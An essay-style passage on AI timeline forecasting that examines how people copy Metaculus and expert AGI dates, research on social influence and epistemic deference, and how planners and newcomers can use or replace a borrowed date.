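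### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied numerical estimates, which are more like AGI dates than guesses about marbles are, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 people for accurate answers to questions such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw their group's average answer in one condition, each individual answer in another, and nothing in a third.

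When participants saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average didn't become more accurate. They still became more confident, because they took their growing agreement as a sign that they were right. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the group became less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reports that the collective error increased, while *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reports only that groups who saw each other's answers did no better than groups who didn't.

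*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* treats the result as surprising because it conflicts with earlier research. In 2005, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that people gave more accurate answers after seeing statistics or arguments from others than after seeing nothing.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured individual errors in groups of six people estimating proportions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after participants first saw the others' answers, but only to 9.8 after they saw them again. In the example of the widely read report, individuals also improved, but the crowd's average got worse. A fall in individual error is therefore compatible with what Lorenz and colleagues found for groups.

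*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* used far more data, with over 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions. In one condition, participants could see the crowd's answer so far before giving their own, much as they can on Metaculus. Seeing other people's answers made the crowd less accurate in some cases, but not all.

The effect of social influence seems to depend on the combination of how people's first estimates are distributed and how far influence is concentrated in a few people. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants. If a few wild guesses distort the average, seeing other people's answers may bring those guesses back into line. But if most people start with the same bias, they converge more tightly on the wrong answer, according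 to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*.

The experiments don't settle whether seeing the community prediction helps or harms the AGI forecast. They used questions with known answers and lasted minutes or hours, whereas AGI forecasters have been able to watch each other for years. Still, exchanging reasons is more likely to help than exchanging only numbers, because a reason can contain information the listener doesn't have.

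Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't bias later ones. On the general AI question, it was probably hidden for only two days, because Metaculus calculates spot scores as of when it reveals the community prediction, unless it states otherwise, and the spot score time for this question was two days after opening. Nearly all of the 1,900 forecasters could therefore see the crowd's date before entering their own.

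### The same ten people

People also copy timelines outside Metaculus, when they tell each other their dates. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report a timeline have worked one out themselves. If so, people treat each other's dates as separate evidence when those dates may all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

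Clarke worried that people would become too sure of their dates, and that the community would think it had settled the question, just because they kept hearing the same views. Groups of friends might also converge on a date just because they talk to each other.

One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would soon reach a certain level. Most said only that smart people they trusted expected it. When the commenter questioned a couple of them further, the prediction traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. He turned out to be right about a year later, but the people who repeated his prediction had added no information to it.

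Another commenter pointed out that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away "because of" some technical obstacle may think they are weighing the technical argument when they are actually trusting the speaker. They may also miss the counterarguments, because the speaker may not know them or may not mention them. Clarke admitted to often making this mistake.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller added that people in a community can also overlook the same things. If they all dismiss the same outside critics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the resulting errors won't cancel out, and their dates can all be wrong in the same direction even if they reached them separately.

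### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke (2023) then tried to find out who the ten people were. *Deference on AI timelines* gives the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk at length. In October 2022, these users each named the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines.

Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with that of the human brain. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Metaculus came below all of them, in the group Clarke labelled "everyone else". Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed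 the order only slightly.

The people named most often were not fully independent of each other either. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. With those three counted as one, the five most-named people amount to about three sources.

The survey only partly supports Clarke's suspicion. A few names did dominate, but Clarke found more variety than expected, and many respondents said they relied on themselves. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, but the survey couldn't detect this because it asked respondents only whom they relied on directly.

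The survey also attracted an unusual group. Anyone could answer, and Clarke advertised it in the post that urged people to be open about deference. People with views of their own had more reason to respond, and a commenter suggested that the results might show whom people *claim* to defer to. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they must check a borrowed view before it counts as independent.

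Metaculus's low rank suggests that well-read forum users in 2022 preferred to borrow from people whose reasoning they could read. It is weak evidence about journalists or newcomers, who are more likely to see the Metaculus date before they hear of Cotra. The general AI question had only about 300 forecasters then, so the ranking might be different today.

### A loop between two forecasts

Metaculus forecasters and the AI Futures Project may be repeating each other's opinions. The general AI page on Metaculus lists the group's November 2026 update among its key factors. Eleven months earlier, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold.

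The evidence that the AI Futures Project influenced Metaculus forecasters is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Metaculus users add key factors and vote on their impact, so at least one forecaster must have considered the project's update relevant, but the list of factors doesn't show how many people changed their forecasts because of it. The AI Futures Project used the crowd's date only for comparison, not in its model. However, its members adjust the model's output by judgement, and the dates they see elsewhere may affect that judgement by an unknown amount.

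Even in a true loop, where the crowd and the group each average in the other's date, neither forecast can move outside the range of their original opinions. Suppose that for the same milestone, the crowd's own reasoning points to 2032 and the group's to 2027. The crowd then gives the group's published date 30% of the weight, the group gives the crowd's date 20%, and both keep adjusting. They settle about three years apart instead of five, with both dates still between 2027 and 2032. But an outsider would see two forecasts that agree more closely than the reasoning behind them does.

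A shared source is a more serious problem. METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress, which influenced Lifland and colleagues most in November, also led many other people to revise their timelines. Mowshowitz cited the AI Futures Project and Christiano as prominent examples. Kokotajlo co-wrote the project's update, so he and Christiano, two of the five people forum users named most often in 2022, both changed their forecasts in the same month after reading the same report.

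METR estimated in its report that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, everyone who relied on the report will have to move their date later, and so will the Metaculus forecasters who followed them.

The same caution applies within the update, which compares several ways of estimating when AI will replace human AI researchers. Most give 2027, and one gives mid-2028. But one method starts from METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another from Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research it has automated. If Anthropic is an unusual company or has misjudged its own progress, both could be wrong together.

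People may still have been right to respond to METR. If a good measurement appears, everyone should take it into account, and their forecasts should move together. The mistake is to count each of those moves as separate evidence.

### Who is harmed by copying

People who copy forecasts mislead themselves when they forget how few sources they have. Suppose someone starts with even odds on AGI arriving by 2035, and then three friends each say 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the friends each started from even odds and found separate evidence, the person could multiply the three odds together to get 343 to 27, or about 93%. If all three friends got their 70% from the same report, the evidence supports only 70%. Someone who doesn't ask where the friends got their number could end up at 93% by counting that report three times.

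Copying also keeps forecasters' own knowledge out of the crowd's forecast. A robotics engineer might have good reason to think that robotic hands are further from assembling a model car than most people realise. That engineer might still see 2030 on the general AI question, assume that 1,900 people must have considered this already, and enter 2030. If others with the same knowledge do the same, the community prediction never reflects it.

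Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so they don't add copied forecasts to it directly. But a person who enters a date from a chatbot counts as a human forecaster, and the chatbot may well have learned that date from articles that quote Metaculus.

Readers who plan around the date without submitting a forecast to Metaculus don't affect the accuracy of the community prediction, however many of them there are.

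People who copy the Metaculus date can mislead others by presenting it as their own. Suppose a survey asks 100 people when AGI will arrive, and 60 of them repeat the Metaculus date. A researcher who averages the survey with the Metaculus forecast, giving each half the weight, has given Metaculus 80% of the weight, 50% directly and 30% through the people who copied it. The 40 people who thought about the question for themselves get the remaining 20%, and the researcher couldn't discover this from the survey's results.

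## When deferring is reasonable and what a borrowed date cannot do

Copying can harm the crowd's forecast and still help the person who copies. Suppose a newcomer's guesses about AGI are typically off by 15 years and the crowd's by five, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate mix weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives the crowd 225/(225 + 25), or 90%. If the newcomer's median is 2040 and the crowd's is 2030, the mix is 2031, with a typical error of about 4.7 years. Copying the crowd's date would be almost as good, with a typical error of five years.

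Nobody knows how wrong the crowd is about when AGI will arrive, so these numbers are only an illustration. But there are also general arguments for deferring to the crowd.

### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should almost always give their own opinion no more weight than that of one *epistemic peer*, someone equally well placed to judge the question. In one example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. An outsider who knew only this should say 60%. Over 10,000 such disputes, taking the average would lead to smaller errors than siding with either of them.

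Adam has no better reason than the outsider does to trust his estimate over Beatrice's, so he should say 60% too. He can't use the shape of the leaves to resist her, because his 80% already reflects it and he would be counting it twice.

The philosopher Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a horse race to defend giving an equally good judge's opinion the same weight as one's own. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each such disagreement. After many races, that friend would be almost certain of being the better judge, without learning which horse won any of them. Elga considers this absurd, so neither friend should be more than 50% confident of being the one who is right.

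Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic working out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should then find the two answers about equally likely. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first would have little reason to move from $43, because checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic.

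Christensen concludes from such cases that people should judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. By that rule, someone who expects AGI in 2050 can't dismiss the Metaculus crowd just because 2030 seems obviously too early to them. They need a separate reason, based on something like the crowd's record or the kind of people in it.

When the other people know more, they deserve more than equal weight. Lewis compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing further from the sundial. Numbers matter too. Elga accepts that a person with 99 peers who have each assessed a question independently should let them swamp their own view, as most people would if 99 others agreed on a different answer to a sum. (AGI forecasters are much less independent than that.)

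The Metaculus crowd's strong general record also supports deferring. The crowd has done worse on AI, but Lewis would ask the sceptic, "How are you better?" The crowd's poor record on AI reduces its advantage but doesn't show that the sceptic forecasts well, and most newcomers have no record on AI at all. Lewis has also looked for people who can reliably tell when experts are wrong. The best contrarians Lewis has found are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not.

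### Whom to defer to

Someone who decides to defer still has to choose whom to trust. Elga offers no general method for rating an advisor, calling the task a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". Lewis gives an example from the early 1940s. Asked whether anyone would soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, explosives experts would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. An outsider would have needed to know some physics to tell which group had the relevant expertise.

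AGI raises the same problem, because superforecasters are experts on forecasting and AI researchers are experts on AI. Todd found that the researchers predicted recent progress more accurately than the superforecasters, and that company leaders came closer still, though they have products to sell. Experts also disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century, while Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months.

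Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer in cases like this. Followed consistently, that advice leads to a wide spread of dates that includes the forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI researchers as well as Metaculus, rather than to April 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord draws much the same conclusion from the disagreement among experts, and thinks it would be reasonable to blend the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who have very different medians.

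People's views about AI also affect whom they regard as a peer. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is clever and well informed, but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann therefore expects Beth to be right about abortion less often than she is, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's position.

Disputes about AGI are more like this than like a disagreement over a restaurant bill. Someone who thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of useful work will distrust forecasters who rely on them, and the same view that makes this person's own date late will make the distrust seem justified. Elga's reasoning permits this distrust when the disagreement is deep enough. In practice, it lets people defer mostly to those who already agree with them. Forecasting questions that have already been settled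 are the obvious neutral test, but so far they provide little evidence about who is right on AGI.

### A specialist against a crowd

One LessWrong commenter would rather have a single expert with a mechanistic model of how AGI might work than all the forecasters in the world who lack one. The commenter argues that forecasters' usual intuitions, such as that projects take longer than their creators expect, help with politics and ordinary technology but are little help in predicting the route to AGI. If the forecasters don't know what remains to be built, averaging more of their forecasts won't supply that knowledge.

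That is a good reason to give knowledgeable people extra weight, and Todd's ranking of researchers above superforecasters fits it. But Kokotajlo and Erdil are both specialists with detailed models, and their timelines have differed by a decade or more. Choosing between them requires the knowledge that the newcomer hoped to get by deferring. Averaging several specialists' timelines avoids the choice but produces a less coherent forecast.

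Eliezer Yudkowsky developed many of the early arguments that AI could be catastrophic. A critic pointed to dramatic predictions from earlier in his career, including one about nanotechnology, and argued that being an original thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. A defender replied that new ideas come from very few people, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which arguments to take seriously. Both can be right, so a newcomer might read Yudkowsky or Christiano to find out what could happen, and use a larger group to judge how likely it is.

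### Two technical problems with deferring

A person who always defers to experts should apparently stop doing so, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concluded that a rule of moving toward the views of those who disagree can give incoherent advice if it covers every subject, including how to handle disagreement. A rule that makes an exception for disagreement itself avoids this problem. Lewis later adopted that exception and admitted that it was inelegant.

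The other problem affects anyone who mixes the crowd's forecast with their own and then reads the news. In *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, the philosopher Alastair Wilson (2010) showed that under Elga's approach, the order in which someone considers a peer's opinion and new evidence can change the result.

Simple averaging is flawed because its result depends on whether one averages before or after updating on news. Suppose a student gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, the crowd gives it 50%, and news then doubles the odds. If the student averages first, the average of 35% rises to 52%. If the student and the crowd each update first, they reach 33% and 67%, which average 50%. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 50% in either order. Epoch AI used the weighted version of this method to combine forecasts in its 2023 review.

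### Two people with the same date

Suppose that on 6 December 2026, Rosa and Tom both have a median of April 2030. Rosa thinks that AGI depends on a discovery that somebody could make at any time, so she assumes a constant chance of arrival. The median is 3.36 years away, so her rate is ln 2 / 3.36, or about 0.21 a year. (This 21% is a hazard rate, which applies continuously to whatever probability remains. Her chance of AGI within any 12 months is 1 − e^−0.21, or about 19%.)

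Tom extrapolates a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He thinks AGI needs ten more doublings of four months each, or 40 months, which also gives a date of April 2030.

A year later there is still no AGI. Rosa's chance per year is unchanged, so her median is still 3.36 years away, which is now April 2031. Tom never expected AGI in 2027, and his new forecast depends on how the trend changed over the year.

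| By December 2027, without AGI | Rosa's median | Tom's median |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling still takes four months | April 2031 | April 2030 |
| Doubling slowed to six months | April 2031 | December 2031 |
| Doubling sped up to three months | April 2031 | June 2029 |

In the middle row, Tom has seen two doublings instead of three, and the remaining eight take 48 months at the new pace. Rosa ignores the trend because she doesn't think task length has much to do with the missing discovery.

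A friend who copied "April 2030" from either Rosa or Tom can't tell whether to say 2030 or 2031 now. The friend also couldn't have worked out the chance of AGI in the following year, which was 19% for Rosa. If Tom's uncertainty follows a bell curve around April 2030 with a standard deviation of one year, he gave AGI only about a 1% chance by December 2027, and the year without AGI moves his median by about four days.

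The quartiles would help the friend. Rosa's are April 2028 and August 2033, while Tom's are August 2029 and December 2030. In October 2026, the Metaculus quartiles were March 2028 and October 2036, which are closer to Rosa's. Anyone with Rosa's entire probability curve, whatever their reasons for it, must respond as she does to the mere fact that a year has passed. But someone could reach the same curve by extrapolating a trend with a very uncertain end point, and that person would respond to news about the trend when Rosa would not.

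Elga's account of deference explains what is missing. Imagine someone who trusts a weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster gives rain a 5% chance. The cloud-seeder shouldn't adopt the 5%, but should believe what the forecaster would say if told about the seeding. Elga writes this as

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where H is the event, P′ is the advisor's set of probabilities and X is whatever the person knows and the advisor doesn't. To use the right-hand side, a person needs to know how the advisor would respond to X. A published date gives only the advisor's answer without X.

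Someone who copies Metaculus's date can keep it current by checking the site again next year, after its forecasters have responded to the news. But checking again doesn't help them decide today what evidence would make them change their plans, or judge whether the few dozen people who moved the date had a good reason.

A forecast that comes with its reasons allows much more than a date alone. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Among other changes, he cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the length of the tasks at which an automated coder would need to succeed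 80% of the time, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A reader who disagrees with that last step can undo it. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. If the trend is a plain exponential, those doublings take four months each and add about six months back to the date. Nobody could make a similar correction to the move from November to April 2030 on Metaculus.

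### What would happen if

Many practical questions about AGI are conditional. A legislator may want to know how long a regulated slowdown would delay it, and a chip company may want to know the same about a chip shortage. The headline date alone can't answer these questions, because it averages over all such possibilities and different assumptions about them can produce the same date.

Suppose forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030 overall, but only a 20% chance under a strict slowdown. If they consider a slowdown 25% likely, the chance without one must be 60%, since 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. If they consider a slowdown 50% likely, the chance without one must be 80%. The slowdown therefore lowers the chance of AGI by April 2030 by 40 percentage points in the first case and 60 in the second, and the legislator can't tell from the crowd's date which case is right.

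The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the Metaculus date includes whatever chance the crowd gives to regulation, war or a financial crash. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from the crowd's allowance for such events.

Tom could at least try to estimate how a chip shortage would change his forecast, whereas Rosa's model doesn't include chips. If a shortage began in December 2027 and stretched his doubling time to eight months, the remaining seven doublings would take 56 months, and his median would move to August 2032. His estimate might be wrong, but a chip analyst could explain why.

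In October 2026, the related questions Metaculus listed beside the two AGI questions were mostly about who would build AGI and what would happen afterward. None was about how a slowdown or a compute shortage would change the date. Few people had answered the questions about what would happen after AGI. The forecast for US employment five years after AGI came from 28 forecasters, and the forecast for economic growth came from 35.

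The dates don't fit together very well either. The median Metaculus forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligence was 28 months, from 357 forecasters. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI at the time. Medians don't add up exactly, and different people answered each question. Forecasters could also believe that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has a robot assemble a model Ferrari. But someone who borrows all three numbers can't tell whether the crowd believes that.

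Even a conditional question with many forecasters might mislead the legislator. Governments are most likely to impose a slowdown when AGI looks dangerously close, so forecasters could reasonably predict an earlier date for AGI with a slowdown than without one, even though the slowdown itself delays it. Estimating a policy's effect requires a view of what causes progress.

### Which choices change between 2028, 2030 and 2035

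A date matters to a plan mainly because it changes the estimated chance that the plan will produce results in time. The table gives the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of a project begun in December 2026, using Rosa's constant chance with three medians.

| Length of project | Median December 2028 | Median April 2030 | Median December 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 81% | 93% |
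| 2 years | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| 5 years | 18% | 36% | 68% |
| 10 years | 3% | 13% | 46% |

Suppose a project is worth something only if it finishes before AGI. A five-year project takes the time of five one-year projects, so it would have to be worth five times as much as one of them even if AGI never came. If the median AGI date is December 2035, it has to be worth about six times as much. That rises to about eight times for a median of April 2030 and 11 times for December 2028.

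On any of the three dates, a five-year project is therefore the right choice if it is worth 20 short ones and the wrong choice if it is worth three. The choice depends on the date only if the project is worth between about six and 11 short ones. That range would be wider for a ten-year project and narrower for work that keeps some of its value after AGI.

Whether to pursue an academic career is among the choices that depend most on when AGI arrives. The Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein told young researchers at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI might arrive within three years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk. He warned that a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work, and that the path from doctorate to tenure was no longer the safe option. A student starting a five-year doctorate would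 probably finish before AGI if the median is 2035, but probably not if it is April 2030. Some of his advice, such as using AI every day without letting it do one's thinking, is good on any of these dates.

Ord forecasts a later date and is more relaxed about long projects. Earlier in 2026, his median for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He estimated that a book needs about five years to have an effect and saw a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would come first, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. Under Rosa's forecast, it would keep only 36%.

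Ord and Metaculus forecast different events, though. Ord chose his milestone because plans need to pay off before the world changes dramatically. A commenter objected that people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord replied that with a precise milestone, a planner would still have to forecast how it related to the real deadline. Someone who borrows the Metaculus date has to make that forecast too, because meeting the Metaculus criteria, such as a robot assembling a toy car, doesn't mark the deadline for their plans.

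Policy choices can also depend on the date. Ord gives the example of US export controls on advanced chips, which hold China back now but also encourage it to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls will have had little time to backfire. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had about 13 years to catch up, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

### Planning for a range of dates

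Ord's main advice is to plan for the whole range. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. A plan for only the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early AI, but thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations and research fields.

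Someone who accepts a wide range of dates doesn't have to divide their effort evenly across it. One commenter agreed with Ord's broad distribution but thought most people should still focus on early dates, because those scenarios are riskier, fewer people are working on them, and it is easier to aim at a world that resembles the present one. Work aimed at 2028 would also usually remain useful in 2035, while work that needs until 2035 would be wasted if AGI came in 2028. This argument is strongest for technical safety work and weaker for a plan that would use up an organisation's money or credibility in two years.

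The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, argues that most timeline updates change no decisions. In the leader's view, people have known for years that the danger is too high and too close, and a good plan should still work if the timeline shifts by a year or two. The leader had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster and worse. They treated the median forecast date as a deadline after which work would count for nothing.

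The arithmetic supports much of this. The crowd gives a 50% chance of a date after April 2030, and moving the median from 2030 to 2028 changes the choice between a five-year project and short ones only if the five-year project is worth between eight and 11 short ones. One critic agreed that people plan too much around a single year but said that timeline research has persuaded people in government who would otherwise have focused on something else. The PauseAI leader thought such forecasts invite quibbling and panic.

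A very early date can still change what a campaigner for a pause does each day. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company hasn't made its AI reliably safe, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or much slower development within 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical work on AI safety would produce results too late for that, so Jurkovic recommends pressing the AI companies directly or lobbying California, and turning to the federal government only after a major AI incident.

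Someone with a median of 2035 could want the same pause and spend three years building support in Congress. The PauseAI leader is right that the goal can stay the same across a wide range of dates, but the way to pursue it sometimes has to change. Jurkovic's plan also depends heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, so anyone deciding whether to switch to it from a slower campaign has to form a view of that report.

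### When to use the crowd's forecast

The crowd's forecast is a sensible default for someone who knows little about AI and would make the same choice whether the date were 2028 or 2035. A charity that needs an assumption for its ten-year plan could use the Metaculus quartiles. It should first check that the question's resolution criteria describe something that matters to it. For most charities, the spread of office automation will matter more than whether an AI can assemble a model car.

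People who have their own model can also use the forecast to check it. If a careful estimate comes out at 2060 and the crowd's date is 2030, the estimate's author should be able to name the assumption behind the difference and give a reason to trust it over the crowd's. An author who can't should probably move some way towards 2030. When sharing the revised date, they should also give the original 2060, so that nobody counts the crowd's forecast twice.

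A borrowed date is a poor basis for a choice that depends on a difference of two or three years. The Metaculus median for general AI was October 2033 in mid-October 2025 and November 2030 a year later. Anyone who would enrol for a doctorate if they expected general AI in 2033, but not if they expected it in 2030, would have reversed a major decision because of a change that Metaculus doesn't explain. They would do better to look for an option that is tolerable under both forecasts, or to study the question themselves.

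The crowd's date is least useful to people who can affect it, because the forecast already includes a guess about whether governments will slow AI down. A minister who reads "2030" and decides there is time to wait may be relying on a date that forecasters chose partly because they expected governments to act.

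## How newcomers move from a borrowed date to their own model

Three people who tried to replace borrowed opinions about AI with their own have written about what helped and what got in the way. These are anecdotes from people already in circles concerned with AI risk, and two are mainly about whether AI is dangerous, not when AGI will arrive. But a newcomer to timelines has much the same problem, since the experts disagree and all seem to know more than the newcomer does.

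### Three attempts to form a view

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda describes his first two years in the field. People told him that he needed an "inside view", a chain of reasoning from basic beliefs to a conclusion that didn't depend on trusting anyone. He thought this meant he had to work out alone, before graduating, whether AI was a real danger and which research would reduce it. Clever people disagreed about both, so the task looked impossible, and the stress nearly made him give up on the field.

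Lowering the stakes helped Nanda. He spent a year on three research internships, knowing he could still go into finance afterwards, and asked the researchers he met why their work mattered. One of them, at OpenAI, had started without clear views and formed them gradually on the job. Nanda's main technique is to summarise the other person's reasoning in his own words and ask what he has got wrong. People find it easier to correct a summary than to teach from nothing, and if he can't restate a step, he knows he is taking it on trust.

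Nanda doubts that thinking for himself makes his beliefs more accurate, because he can easily find cleverer people who have thought for longer, and he can average several of their views. He values his own views mostly because they motivate him and improve his research. In his toy example, ten good researchers each hold a different view. He should give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would get more research done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's view.

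Knowing the technology doesn't guarantee a view either. In 2022 a data scientist in Finland, with a degree in machine learning and five years of experience, wrote about failing to form an opinion on AI risk. She had read two well-known books, taken an online course and followed many links from friends. Reading more didn't help much, because she couldn't see why other people found the same texts convincing. When she asked what they had read before being persuaded, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI was important and had started reading because of that.

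She also felt social pressure. In discussions she slipped into a "me but AI safety compatible" mode, using the right jargon and sounding more confident than she was. New arguments changed what she said in that mode but not her real opinions. She was afraid of both answers. If AI risk was real, her teachers and colleagues were wrong, and if it wasn't, she might have to leave a movement she liked. She asked her friends whether they would still be friends if she dropped the question, and they said they would. That helped, as did writing the whole story down. She still had no settled view at the end, but she planned to find someone who would explain their own thinking instead of sending another link.

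In March 2026 a LessWrong user described not knowing whose AI timelines to trust. Forecasters like Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra had spent thousands more hours on the subject, so the user saw little point in doing anything except choosing one of them, but had no way to choose. Half joking, the user considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

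The user later concluded that reasoning about other people's reliability had been a way to avoid thinking about AI. Nobody can defer neutrally, because choosing between superforecasters and the heads of AI companies means weighing track record against inside information, and it takes some knowledge of AI to judge which matters more. The user decided to start learning about AI directly.

Rolling a die to choose a forecaster has some merit. Clarke thinks that some people should do serious work on each of several assumptions about timelines, and a hundred people rolling dice would spread themselves across those assumptions. But for deciding what to believe, one forecaster picked at random will on average be less accurate than the mean of all six.

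All three did better with small tasks, such as restating one researcher's argument or asking a friend one direct question. None of them made progress by deciding in general how far to trust experts.

### An order of work

These accounts and the habits of people who publish forecasts suggest the following order of steps for someone starting to forecast AI timelines. Nobody seems to have tested whether following it produces more accurate dates.

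1. Name the source of the date currently in use, whether it is Metaculus, a friend or an article, and keep naming it when repeating the date, as Clarke advises.
2. Fix a definition that someone could check, such as "AI that completes software projects of one working month 80% of the time".
3. Write down an independent impression before looking at the crowd's forecast. Nanda suggests spending an hour with a blank document, first making a case and then attacking it. People who already know that the crowd says 2030 can't forget it, but they can ask which of their reasons they would still give if the crowd said 2045.
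4. List the assumptions and, beside each, an observation that would change it.
5. Compare the result with the crowd's forecast for the same definition, and look for the assumption that explains the gap.
6. Decide how far to move towards the crowd, and record this all-things-considered view separately from the independent impression.
7. Log each later change with its date and reason.

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025, Kokotajlo publicly listed what would change his mind, so he couldn't decide later that those tests had never mattered. If AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would move toward earlier dates, and if it only doubled, toward later ones. He also thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. By July, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already more than three times what those two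 and xAI had together at the end of 2025.

A log should include a range as well as a median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a prediction made on 14 January that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the figure would be less than 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than 40. At the time, the best measured model managed five-hour tasks. Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% range for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the figure was about a working week, close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given a one in five chance of exceeding. A reader who has the range as well as the median can see that the forecast was too low but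 not wildly wrong.

People who make a detailed forecast can also check it against events and correct it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures in their scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen eight months late, in December 2027.

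### Reasons that are really deference

A newcomer who lists technical assumptions behind a date may still be deferring to someone else, and can check by changing one of the assumptions. Suppose they have written down a trusted friend's argument that AGI will come by 2030 because the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If they have no idea how the date would change if the doubling took seven months, they believe 2030 because the friend does.

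The people who supply the reasons may also be self-selected. A commenter on Clarke's post gave the example of philosophers of religion, about 70% of whom accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of philosophers in general. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers are also more likely to choose the subject. Similarly, people who spend years forecasting AGI may have taken it up because they already expected AGI soon.

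Nanda treats deference as a matter of degree. In one of his examples, he moved from "AGI will happen eventually" to a timeline of about 30 years by comparing AI's computing power with the brain's. The second view is more detailed, but he still took it partly on trust that computing power is the main constraint. Newcomers can include borrowed claims in their notes, as long as they mark which ones are borrowed.

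### A model with three inputs

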